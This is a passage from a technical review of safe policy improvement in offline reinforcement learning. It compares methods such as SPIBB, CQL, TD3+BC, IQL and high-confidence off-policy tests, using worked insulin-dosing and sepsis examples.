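Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that caps the probability of a rare action at its baseline value. In the worked state nothing changes, because dose 3 has the highest estimated value and stays at its cap of 0.1. But if that estimate were −0.5, the variant would stop giving dose 3 and always choose dose 2, while SPIBB would still give dose 3 to 10% of patients.

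The safety theorem does not cover this variant, because the variant acts on poor estimates for rare actions. If three patients happened to do badly on a good dose, it could abandon that dose. However, the mistake loses at most the benefit that the baseline was already getting from the dose. The variant was usually safer than SPIBB in simulations where the baseline produced the data. Laroche and colleagues' explanation is that a sensible baseline tends to take better-than-average actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often bad. The advantage disappeared when the data came from a policy acting at random.

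Both versions treat 19 records and 21 records very differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with an error budget ε for each state. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, requires

Σ over actions of e(s, a) × |new probability − baseline probability| ≤ ε.

The error e(s, a) shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, so the policy can change more for common actions than for rare ones. SPIBB is the special case where e is infinite for rare state-action pairs and ε/2 for all others.

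In the worked state, let e be 1/√n for a dose recorded n times, and let the budget be 0.1. Each unit of probability moved from dose 1 to dose 3 uses 0.071 + 0.577 = 0.648 units of the budget and adds 0.40 to the estimated value. Moving it to dose 2 instead uses 0.229 units but adds only 0.05. Dose 3 offers more estimated gain for the same budget, so Soft-SPIBB uses the whole budget on it. The probabilities become 0.446, 0.300 and 0.254. If dose 3 is really worth 0.9, the policy's value is 0.617, which beats SPIBB's 0.585. If it is worth −1, the value is 0.134, far below the baseline's 0.365. Soft-SPIBB takes some of the risk that SPIBB avoids, and the amount depends on ε.

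Nadjahi and colleagues prove two guarantees. One covers policies whose actions have a non-negative average estimated advantage over the baseline in every state. With high probability, such a policy loses at most εVmax/(1−γ) relative to the baseline. In the 25-state example, keeping the loss to 0.1 requires ε = 0.005. Under their formula for e, the policy may then move about 6% of the probability from one action to another if each has 10,000 records. This guarantee holds if the algorithm improves the baseline once and stops.

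If the algorithm repeats the improvement step until it converges, the guarantee requires a further assumption. The expected error at the next state and action, under the baseline, must be less than 1/γ times the error at the current pair. With γ = 0.95, the error can grow by no more than about 5% per step in expectation. A common dose that often leads to rare conditions can violate this assumption. The resulting bound also loosens with the cube of 1/(1−γ), whereas SPIBB's is proportional to 1/(1−γ) for a given Vmax.

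### Tighter guarantees for the same algorithm

Wienhöft and colleagues left SPIBB unchanged and improved the proof. They treat each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions. After a dose, glucose might be low with probability 0.1, in range with probability 0.6 and high with probability 0.3. The same probabilities result from first asking whether glucose is low (yes with probability 0.1) and, if not, whether it is in range (yes with probability 0.667). This adds intermediate states but does not change the value of any policy. Each step then has at most two outcomes, so a constant replaces the term 2^|S|.

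The required number of records per pair then grows with the logarithm of the number of states, rather than almost in proportion to it. In the 25-state example, the threshold for ζ = 0.1 falls only from 32.8 million to about 18.3 million. With 1,000 states, it falls from about 900 million to about 28 million. Wienhöft and colleagues reduce the 25-state threshold further, to about 13.3 million, with a more exact calculation for two-outcome events based on the incomplete beta function.

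### Leaving the other decisions to clinicians

SPIBB cannot copy a ward's mixed practice unless someone first estimates its probabilities. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the algorithm abstain. Its method, Decision Points RL, recommends an action only at *decision points*. These are states where some action appears in the records at least N times and has an estimated value at least equal to the average for recorded practice in that state. In every other state the policy returns "defer", and the clinician, who may know things about the patient that the records leave out, decides as usual.

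In the worked state, the 243 recorded results average about 0.51. Dose 2 passes both tests, with 40 records and an estimate of 0.55, but dose 3 fails because it has only three records. The policy therefore always gives dose 2, and the policy's true value is 0.55 regardless of dose 3's value. If dose 3's true value is 0.9, the policy does slightly worse than the written baseline, which has a value of 0.555. The method guarantees improvement only over the practice that produced the records, which here differs from the baseline.

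A state can be a decision point even if the states that follow it are poorly recorded. Suppose a common dose leads to a hundred different conditions, each appearing only twice in the records. A method that lowers its estimates for rare state-action pairs may reject the dose because of what follows, even if the hundreds of patients who received it did well. Decision Points RL averages the total reward that followed the dose in the records, so its estimate uses the outcomes of all those patients.

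The method's guarantee replaces the numbers of states and actions with C, the number of pairs that the records contain at least N times. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(Vmax/(1−γ)) × √(ln(C/δ)/N).

The table compares the guarantees for the 25-state example, ignoring any estimated gain. It assumes that values lie between 0 and 1 and, for Decision Points RL, that all 100 pairs pass the threshold.

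| Guarantee | Records per changed pair for ζ = 0.1 | ζ at N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues | 32.8 million | 128 |
| SPIBB, two-outcome proof of Wienhöft and colleagues | 18.3 million | 96 |
| SPIBB, beta-function version of Wienhöft and colleagues | 13.3 million | 63 |
| Decision Points RL, Sharma and colleagues | 304,000 | 12 |

The requirement for Decision Points RL is about one hundredth of the original. But no policy here can lose more than 1, so at N = 20 all four guarantees rule out no possible loss. Decision Points RL needs about 3,000 records per pair before its guarantee rules anything out.

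Sharma and colleagues tested Decision Points RL on a 10 × 10 grid, with data from a simulated expert that acted perfectly except in a few states, where it took the worst action 90% of the time. With 10 to 500 recorded runs, the method's worst results were better than those of the competing methods, and its average was similar. This setup suits the method because the expert makes its mistakes in a few states and the data there are plentiful. The method also learned good policies for Atari games from 100,000 samples from an expert that took the worst action half the time.

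They also applied the method to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Because the patients' states are continuous, the method counted recorded patients within a fixed distance of the current one and required at least 50. It deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time, and it was the only method tested whose estimated value exceeded that of the clinicians. A doctor could quickly review so few recommendations. But no patient was treated under the policy, and the estimate comes from the same kind of records that make offline learning difficult. For continuous states, the method also considers only one change at a time, followed by a return to usual practice, so it cannot plan a new course of treatment over several hours.

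### Sharing records between states

Another way to get more pairs over the threshold is to pool their records. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) does this when designers know that several pairs follow the same probabilities, even if the probabilities themselves are unknown. For example, a machine part may fail at the same rate in several configurations. If dose 3 has three records in each of nine states, and patients in all nine respond identically, the pooled count is 27, which exceeds N = 20. SPIBB's proof still applies, because pooling identical experiments gives a larger sample of one experiment.

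Their second technique removes actions that cannot be optimal whatever the probabilities are. If one action leads to a total reward of at least 4 even with the worst luck, and another to at most 3 even with the best, the algorithm can remove the second without using any data.

Engelen and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,024 times, with N = 200 in most cases. On a grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, pooling achieved similar results with less than a hundredth of the data. In simulations of a taxi problem and Pac-Man, removing hopeless actions reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 100. A more thorough way of finding such actions took six hours to check one state-action pair, so it is impractical for now.

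Pooling also led to larger losses than ordinary SPIBB when policies did worse than the baseline, as some did in the taxi problem, the rock-paper-scissors game and a resource-gathering task. An error in the estimate of a shared probability affects every state that uses it. In rock-paper-scissors, raising N from 200 to 1,000 suppressed these losses, and pooling still reduced the amount of data needed.

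Engelen and colleagues note that all the observed losses were within the guaranteed margin ζ. This is not very reassuring, because the margins were wide: 2,895 for the taxi problem and 41.36 for rock-paper-scissors at N = 200. Each round of rock-paper-scissors scores −1, 0 or 1, and two policies can differ by at most 40 over the whole game, so no loss could have exceeded the margin at N = 200. At N = 1,000 the margin is 19.09, which still allows a loss of almost one point per round.

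The smaller data requirement is justified only if the shared structure is real. The probability of slipping on ice may well be the same in every square of a simulated grid, but patients with and without kidney disease may clear insulin at different rates. If they do, pooling their records would let a dose meet the data threshold by counting patients who respond to it differently.

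## How do deep learning methods hold a policy near recorded behaviour?

SPIBB's counts are of little use with many continuous measurements, because almost every count is 0 or 1. Splitting each of 70 features in Desman and colleagues' insulin records in two at its median would create 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, possible states. The 5,228 patients supply only about 125,000 decisions over 24 hours. Because their measurements are correlated, real patients fall into a small fraction of these states, but few would match exactly.

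Deep learning methods replace the table of states with neural networks, which apply what they learn from one patient to similar patients. These methods keep the policy near the recorded actions instead of counting how many patients received each dose. This loses information about the number of patients, because a model of recorded behaviour estimates only the share of similar patients who received a dose. One patient in ten and 1,000 in 10,000 both give 10%.

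Researchers published four influential methods of this kind between 2018 and 2021, and newer work still builds on them or uses them for comparison.

### BCQ: limiting the candidate actions

Along with their diagnosis of extrapolation error, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy, *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ). An obvious approach would be to estimate the probability of every action and exclude the improbable ones, but this is difficult when actions are continuous and have many dimensions. BCQ only needs to draw samples:

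1. A generative model trained on the records proposes n actions for the current state.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ to raise its estimated value.
3. The policy takes the adjusted proposal with the highest Q.

With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the records. As n grows and Φ widens to the full range of actions, it becomes ordinary value maximisation. In the three-dose state used earlier, 3 of 243 recorded patients received dose 3. Ten proposals from a perfect model of those records would include dose 3 about 12% of the time, and 100 proposals would include it about 71% of the time. BCQ chooses dose 3 whenever it is proposed, because it has the highest estimated value.

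Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on 100,000 transitions from a simulated expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this noisy expert. It also matched or beat the recorded behaviour in their other tests, although plain imitation did best when all the data came from an expert.

The guarantee covers a simpler version, with a finite table of states and actions and an environment where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Starting from any recorded state, this version does at least as well as the recorded behaviour, provided the records also show what happened after each next state. A single record is enough to establish an action's immediate effect in such an environment, whereas a single patient who did well on an unusual dose is much weaker evidence of that dose's effect.

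### CQL: lowering the value of unrecorded actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the choice of actions free and changed the value estimates instead. Their method, CQL, trains Q to minimise

α × average[ln Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ × average[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

The averages run over the recorded pairs (s, a), and the sum runs over all possible actions a′. The second term is the usual one, with a target equal to the reward plus γ times the estimated value of what follows. In the first term, the logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest estimates in each state. The part after the minus sign raises the estimate for the recorded action. A larger α strengthens both effects.

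In a version that is easier to analyse, CQL in effect subtracts α × (Σ π(a)²/b(a) − 1) from the policy's value in each state, where π is the learned policy and b is the recorded behaviour. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this penalty as the Pearson χ² divergence, which is zero only if the policy copies the recorded behaviour. If 3 of 243 patients received dose 3, a policy that always gives it would incur a penalty of α × (243/3 − 1) = 80α. With α = 0.01, the policy's estimated value would fall from 0.90 to 0.10. If treatment ended after this one decision, the best compromise would give dose 3 to about 25% of patients at α = 0.01 and to fewer than 4% at α = 0.1. These percentages would be the same if 300 of 24,300 patients had received the dose, although the estimate of its value would then be far more reliable.

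Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough relative to the sampling error, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. They also prove safe policy improvement over the recorded behaviour, up to a margin ζ that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to each state. When measurements are continuous, most recorded states are visited only once, however large the archive, so this second result gives a hospital little reassurance.

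### TD3+BC: adding an imitation term

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest change that would make a standard algorithm, TD3, work offline. TD3 already guards against overestimation by *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)'s account, because it uses the smaller of two value estimates. TD3+BC adds a penalty for behaving differently from the records (BC stands for behaviour cloning, or imitation) and chooses the policy that maximises

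average[λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²].

The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of Q. Without this division, doubling all rewards would halve the relative weight of imitation.

If λQ rises by 1 for each extra unit of insulin, the best trade-off is a dose half a unit above the recorded average. If extrapolation error makes λQ rise by 20 per unit, the policy's dose ends up ten units above the average, because the penalty discourages large departures but does not cap them.

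On 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks, TD3+BC scored a total of 979, compared with 595 for imitation and 764 for CQL. A score of 100 on one dataset is roughly expert performance. TD3+BC took 39 minutes to train, while CQL took more than four hours. Such scores can be hard to reproduce. On one dataset of mixed quality, Fujimoto and Gu obtained 27 for CQL using the original code, while Kumar and colleagues had reported 62.

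Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of policies trained offline, including those trained with their own method, varied widely from one run of a task to the next, even when the average was good. Policies trained by trial and error with the same algorithm did not show this variation. Fujimoto and Gu suspected that the offline policies were reaching unfamiliar states, and they questioned whether such policies suit safety-critical uses.

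Fujimoto and Gu offer no safety theorem, but Choi and colleagues prove a conditional result for improvement steps of this kind. If the value estimates for the old and new policies are each wrong by at most ε on average over the recorded states, an exactly solved step cannot lower the average true value over those states by more than 2ε. The theorem does not show that ε is small. When applied to TD3+BC, it also compares the new policy with the average of the recorded actions, not with the recorded behaviour itself.

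### What a KL penalty does to probabilities

For policies that assign a probability to each action, a common choice is to penalise KL divergence from the baseline. In a single state, with baseline probabilities b(a) and fixed value estimates Q(a), the problem is to maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/b(a)),

where the probabilities π(a) must sum to 1 and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution takes three steps:

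1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to π(a) is therefore the same constant, c, for every action: Q(a) − β ln(π(a)/b(a)) − β = c.
2. Rearranging gives ln(π(a)/b(a)) = Q(a)/β − (c + β)/β. The last term is the same for all actions.
3. Taking exponentials gives π(a) = b(a) exp(Q(a)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ b(a) exp(Q(a)/β) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

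The new probability is proportional to the baseline probability times exp(Q/β). The table applies the formula to the three-dose state.

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Times recorded | 200 | 40 | 3 |
| Estimated value | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| New probability, β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| New probability, β = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

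The formula does not include the number of records, so dose 3 would get the same probabilities with 3,000 records as with three. SPIBB would leave dose 3 at 10%. If dose 3 is really worth −1, the policy's true value is 0.30 at β = 1 and −0.75 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.365 for the baseline.

The formula limits how much more likely an action can become than under the baseline. If the estimated values in a state span a range R, an action can become at most exp(R/β) times as likely. For R = 0.4, this limit is about 1.5 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.1.

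### IQL: never querying unrecorded actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced *implicit Q-learning* (IQL) in 2021. As Choi and colleagues describe it, IQL learns Q and V from recorded transitions, and its training targets use only recorded actions. A wrong value estimate for an untried dose therefore cannot spread to the estimates for earlier hours.

IQL then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with better estimates. It maximises

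average[exp(adv(s, a)/β) × ln π(a|s)].

This weighting approximates the KL solution with the recorded behaviour as the baseline. Common actions appear more often in the average, which supplies the factor b(a). Using the advantage instead of Q gives the same result because V(s) cancels within each state. In the three-dose state, with β = 0.1, each record of dose 3 counts about 55 times as much as a record of dose 1.

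These weights still depend on noisy estimates. Even if the learner evaluates only recorded doses, a dose can look excellent because three patients who received it happened to do well. The final policy can also choose unrecorded actions. For example, if the records contain only doses of two and six units and the policy draws doses from a bell curve, the curve may centre on four. Choi and colleagues give no safe-improvement bound for IQL, and the KL formula does not provide one because it does not account for errors in the estimates.

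### Matching the records or staying within their support

*Distribution matching* penalises a policy for choosing actions in proportions that differ from those in the records. A *support constraint* lets the proportions change, as long as the policy uses only well-recorded actions.

Suppose 90% of clinicians give a dose with a reward of 0.5 and 10% give one with a reward of 0.7, with thousands of records for each. A KL penalty raises the share of patients given the better dose from 10% to only 12% at β = 1, and to 45% at β = 0.1. A support constraint lets the policy give everyone the better dose. Support constraints therefore suit records of mixed quality, where the policy should copy the better clinicians rather than the average one. Matching the recorded proportions is safer when the clinicians are consistently good or when the reward omits important harms, because it keeps the policy close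 to what people have seen in practice.

Matching can also fail in a more basic way when clinicians disagree. On the ward split between two and six units, TD3+BC's average penalty is 4 for a policy that gives four units, but 8 for one that gives either recorded dose. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, describe how such records pull policies towards an ineffective average. Their method gives more weight to recorded actions near the policy's current choice. If the policy currently gives 5.5 units, the six-unit records get about 98% of the weight and the two-unit records 2%. The method then discards actions with very low weights and anchors the policy to a weighted median of the rest, which here is six units, whether or not that is a good dose. Averaged over ten training runs per task, it scored highest on five of nine D4RL tasks. On one dataset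 recorded during another learner's training, it scored 102, compared with 61 for TD3+BC.

Plain imitation also struggles with records of mixed quality. *Expert or not?* (2025) explains that offline reinforcement learning can instead combine useful parts of several imperfect sequences. Kumar and colleagues found a large advantage for CQL, which scored 110.5 on a mixture of random and expert data for the hopping robot, while imitation scored 10.1 and the best other method 11.1. However, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that CQL's scores on two other robots fall as the share of random data rises.

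BCQ comes close to a support constraint, because it can choose the best proposed action however rarely clinicians chose it. The KL solution also approaches a support constraint as β approaches zero. Unlike SPIBB's threshold, neither method checks whether there are enough records to judge an action.

### The records may not reflect the approved baseline

The improvement guarantees of BCQ, CQL and Decision Points RL are for the new policy relative to the recorded behaviour, not to an approved chart.

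The choice of baseline also changes the learned policy. In the three-dose state, the approved baseline gives dose 3 to 10% of patients, but staff gave it to only 1.2%. At β = 0.1, the KL formula gives dose 3 a probability of 83% when the policy is held to the approved baseline and 38% when it is held to the recorded behaviour. The recorded behaviour is the safer baseline here. The approved baseline would be safer if staff had habitually given a risky dose that the chart forbids, because a policy held to the records could then give that dose more often.

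### Limiting the states as well as the actions

A policy can take familiar actions and still reach unfamiliar states. *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) therefore lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar states directly. It uses a learned model to predict which states the policy could reach one step beyond the records. Its safe-improvement theorem again takes the behaviour implied by the data as its baseline.

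Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, go further and limit the whole course of treatment. Their method, OGSRL, learns a model of how patients respond and a classifier, the *guardian*, that marks state-action pairs outside the region the records cover. Each such pair adds a cost. The method then looks for the policy that gives the highest reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. Separate limits cover harms that clinicians can define, such as oxygen saturation below 92% and low urine output.

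Yan and colleagues applied the method to 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy used 13 measurements that change over time to choose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was higher when a standard organ-failure score was lower.

Adding the guardian raised the constrained learner's average estimated reward from 7.7 to 111, compared with 73.5 for the clinicians. The learner's decisions matched the clinicians' about 55% of the time with the guardian and almost never without it. With the guardian, its estimated mortality was 1.4%, 78% lower than the clinicians' 6.3%.

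These gains are estimates from old records and a learned model, and no patient was treated under the policy. Adding the guardian to CQL raised its estimated reward from 93 to 110 but also raised its estimated mortality from 4.9% to 5.5%, so at least one of these measures is an unreliable guide to whether the guardian helps patients. The contrast between 7.7 and 111 is better evidence that a learner can exploit errors in its patient model when nothing keeps it near the data.

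The theorems guarantee that, with high probability, the policy stays inside the covered region for a chosen number of steps, respects the clinical limits and comes close to the best policy that meets both conditions. They do not cover how it compares with the clinicians. They also assume a polynomial classifier, whereas the experiments used a kernel-based approximation. The sample-size condition is hard to use as practical guidance. With a failure probability of 5% and a difference of 0.01 between the two coverage settings in the formula, 13 records would satisfy it, which is too few to outline a region defined by 13 measurements and two doses.

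### One improvement step or several

The methods described so far hold the policy to one fixed anchor. Choi and colleagues asked whether several smaller steps, each anchored to the policy from the previous step, work better than one large step. With an exact KL penalty and fixed value estimates, both approaches give the same policy. For example, four steps at β = 0.4 multiply the baseline probabilities by exp(Q/0.4) four times, which is equivalent to one step at β = 0.1. With the squared-distance penalty used in TD3+BC, several steps can produce policies that no single step can reach.

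Chains of one to four policies were trained on nine simulated locomotion tasks, with four training runs per setting. The parameter T, equal to half of TD3+BC's weight on estimated value, controlled the total size of the improvement. A larger T ties the policy less closely to the recorded behaviour.

| Total step size T | Average score, one step (TD3+BC) | Average score, four steps |
|---|---|---|
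| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

TD3+BC's usual setting corresponds to T = 1.25, where a single step already works well. The main benefit of four steps is that they work across a wider range of settings. This would matter to a hospital, which cannot tune T on patients. But Choi and colleagues drew the boundaries between the ranges after seeing the results, and values of T chosen on some simulated robots gave mixed results on others. Even with four steps, a quarter of the task and setting combinations with T above 1.5 had an average score below 20.

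Re-anchoring may not explain the improvement. In a control experiment that anchored every later policy to the first one, the average score differed by less than one point. The improvement may instead come from the first policy in the chain, which takes a smaller step and stays closer to the records. Only this policy supplies the actions used to train the value estimates. The last policy, which is the one put into use, ended up farther from the recorded actions than ordinary TD3+BC. Staying close while learning values can thus improve the score without keeping the final policy close to the baseline. Any protection that depends on the final policy's closeness would then be weaker, despite the higher simulated score.

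## Can a new policy be tested against the baseline before it is used?

A hospital can also use the baseline as a fallback, keeping current practice unless a statistical test on past records shows with high confidence that a candidate policy is better. The candidate can come from any learning method and does not have to stay close to the baseline. The test is the hard part because it has to estimate the value of one policy from records that another policy produced, a task called *off-policy evaluation*.

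### Reweighting the records

*Importance sampling* weights each patient by the probability that the new policy would give the doses the patient received, divided by the probability that clinicians would. Suppose in each of two hours clinicians give a high dose with probability 0.25 and a low dose with probability 0.75, while the new policy would give each with probability 0.5. The ratio is then 2 for a high dose and 2/3 for a low dose, and a patient's weight is the product of the ratios for their two doses. The table covers 16 patients, each scored by the number of hours their glucose was in range.

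| Doses | Patients | Weight of each | Score of each | Patients × weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| High, low | 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 4 |
| Low, high | 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 4 |
| Low, low | 9 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

The recorded average is 0.5 hours per patient. Dividing the weighted total of 16 hours by the 16 patients gives an estimate of 1 hour per patient for the new policy. The estimate is correct because the new policy would put a quarter of patients in each row. But half the total comes from one patient, so if that patient had spent no time in range, the estimate would have been 0.5 hours.

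Importance sampling needs no model of how patients respond. Its errors average out to zero over many archives if clinicians sometimes give each dose that the new policy might give. Its weights must also use the clinicians' true probabilities of giving each dose, which a medical archive does not supply, and the recorded state must include everything that affected both the dose and the outcome.

### Why long sequences defeat importance sampling

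Suppose clinicians give two doses equally often and the new policy always gives the higher one. The probability ratio for each high dose is 2, so a record of ten high doses in a row has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Only one patient in 1,024 has such a record, and every other patient has a weight of zero. An archive of 5,000 patients would contain about five usable records. With 24 hourly decisions, the weight is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, and the archive would almost certainly contain no usable records.

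Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, bound the error of importance sampling by a quantity proportional to √(Cᴴ/n), where C is the largest probability ratio at any one decision, H is the number of decisions and n is the number of recorded sequences. They show how the method wastes data using a problem with two actions and a single state. A moderate amount of data shows what each action yields, which is enough to evaluate any policy. Importance sampling still needs exponentially more data as the sequence grows, because it relies on whole recorded sequences that match the new policy's choices.

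The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of records collected under the new policy that would give the same precision. A common formula is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a record's weight. For the 16 patients in the table, it gives 9. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler measure, the number of patients with non-zero weight, which is never lower than the formula's result.

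One learned policy for treating sepsis chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a non-zero weight and could be used to evaluate it. Even for a policy that always took the physicians' most common action in each state, only 167 could be used. The patients used to evaluate the learned policy stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay offers fewer chances for the physicians' choices to differ from the policy's.

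### Weighted importance sampling

*Weighted importance sampling* divides the total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. In the table, that sum equals the number of patients. If there had by chance been two patients with two high doses and eight with two low doses, ordinary importance sampling would have estimated 1.5 hours and the weighted version 1.23. If there had been none with two high doses and ten with two low doses, the ordinary estimate would have been 0.5 and the weighted one 0.64. The weighted estimate is closer to the true value of 1 in both cases, and it never falls outside the range of the recorded scores. But it has some bias, which disappears as the archive grows. It needs the same conditions as the ordinary version.

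Gottesman and colleagues show that this bias can be serious. The ordinary estimates for their sepsis policy were too large by many orders of magnitude. The weighted ones looked realistic, but one version ranked a policy of never giving fluids or blood-pressure drugs above all the others, including the physicians'. Only patients who had received neither treatment matched that policy, and they were less ill to begin with. Weighting can correct for this only if the archive has enough very ill patients who went untreated and the state description captures how ill they were.

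Some researchers avoid the weights and check whether patients did best when the clinician's dose was close to the one the policy recommended. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern for their learned policy, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which is enough to produce the pattern. Desman and colleagues reported a similar association for insulin, which is therefore weak evidence that their policy is better than the clinicians.

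### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* estimates the new policy's Q by repeated regression, without multiplying any ratios:

1. For the last decision, fit a model that predicts the reward from the state and the dose.
2. For the decision before it, add the recorded reward to γ times the model's prediction for the next state, using the dose that the new policy would choose there. Fit a model to these sums.
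3. Repeat back to the first decision, then average the predictions over patients' starting states and the new policy's doses.

In the example with ten decisions and two doses, if patients' states never change, 5,000 patients supply about 25,000 records of each dose. Fitted Q-evaluation can use all of these records, while importance sampling uses only those from about five patients.

The method assumes that the state contains everything relevant about the patient's past, and that the records cover the state-action pairs the new policy would reach. Standard proofs also assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that the regression can represent the target at each step, whatever function it returned for the following step. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) explains that, with coverage and completeness, the amount of data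 needed does not depend on the number of states.

Completeness is a stronger condition than being able to represent the right answer. Suppose the regression fits only straight lines in glucose, and the policy's true value is a straight line. If next hour's glucose is a curved function of this hour's, a slightly wrong line at one step can still produce a curved target at the step before. The regression cannot fit the curve, and the errors may grow from step to step. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) removes the requirement by weighting each record by how much more often the new policy would reach that state and action than the data does. The weights must also be estimated from the data, so the method needs a good model of them as well as of the values.

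When few records match the new policy, importance-sampling estimates usually vary widely, so the user can see that they are unreliable. With fitted Q-evaluation, the problem may be harder to see, because extrapolation error in the regression can produce an estimate that is stable but wrong. Gottesman and colleagues saw this kind of error with a learned model of patients. The model's estimate of their sepsis policy's value was roughly 50 to 70, on a scale where 50 already meant that no patient died.

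### High-Confidence Policy Improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned off-policy evaluation into a decision rule called HCPI. The user chooses a minimum acceptable value, usually the baseline's, and an error rate δ.

1. Put one fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for the policy with the highest estimated value among those likely to pass the test.
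3. Apply importance sampling to the test set, and compute a lower bound that exceeds the candidate's true value with probability at most δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise report that there is no solution, and the baseline stays in use.

For example, suppose the baseline is worth 0.60, and a candidate's weighted results on 400 test patients average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.05, so the 95% lower bound is about 0.70 − 1.65 × 0.05 = 0.62. This is above 0.60, so the candidate passes. If the weights vary more and the standard deviation is 2, the bound falls to about 0.54 and the hospital keeps the baseline. With that standard deviation, the hospital would need about 1,100 test patients to accept the same candidate.

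If the minimum equals the baseline's true value, this rule meets the safe policy improvement criterion with a margin of zero. But Thomas and colleagues set the minimum to an estimate of the baseline's value, and δ does not account for the error in that estimate. They also assume that patients and their responses stay the same over time. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) adapts the procedure to changing conditions by testing predicted future performance.

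Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the bound. The strictest, from their *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The second, a t-test, assumes the average is normally distributed. The third, the bootstrap, estimates how much the average varies by resampling the records. On 100,000 artificial samples with occasional very large values, as importance sampling tends to produce, the strict bound was never too high. The rate at which the t-test's bound was too high started low and approached the permitted 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's rate stayed near 5% throughout.

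A more cautious test needs more data before it accepts a new policy. In a simulated task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, HCPI with the strict bound never changed the policy when given 50 recorded runs. It found improvements with 900, and with 5,000 all three bounds led to an optimal policy. When Thomas and colleagues ran the procedure repeatedly, it wrongly accepted policies in fewer than 0.6% of cases on this task and never on two others.

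When a test has a 5% error rate, more than 5% of the policies it accepts can be worse than the baseline. Suppose hospitals test 100 candidates, of which 90 are slightly worse than the baseline and 10 are better, and the test detects 30% of real improvements. On average, it would accept up to 4.5 of the worse candidates and 3 of the better ones, so 60% of the accepted policies could be worse.

### Testing more than once

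The error rate δ applies to a single test. If a hospital tests two candidates on the same records and adopts whichever passes, the chance of accepting a bad policy can reach 2δ. HCPI avoids this by choosing one candidate before using the test set.

Repeating the whole procedure raises the chance of wrongly accepting a policy at least once. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* put this chance at no more than 2δ over k rounds, where δ is the limit for a single round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to kδ. For ten rounds at δ = 5%, the limit is 50%, and the chance could be as high as about 40% if the tests were independent.

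The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, tests each of k candidates at an error rate of δ/k. With five candidates and an overall δ of 5%, each test runs at 1%. The multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.65 to 2.33, so detecting the same improvement takes about twice as many records. Testing several candidates can still be worthwhile because, as *CSPI-MT* (2024) points out, a single candidate often fails the test when the data are noisy, and the policy then never changes. *CSPI-MT* computes bounds that hold for several candidates at once.

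This correction is not enough if analysts study the test records after a failure and design the next candidate around them. The new candidate then partly fits chance patterns in those records, so an unbiased test needs unused data. A hospital with one archive can get such data only by waiting for more patients or by setting some records aside in advance.

### Testing for specific harms

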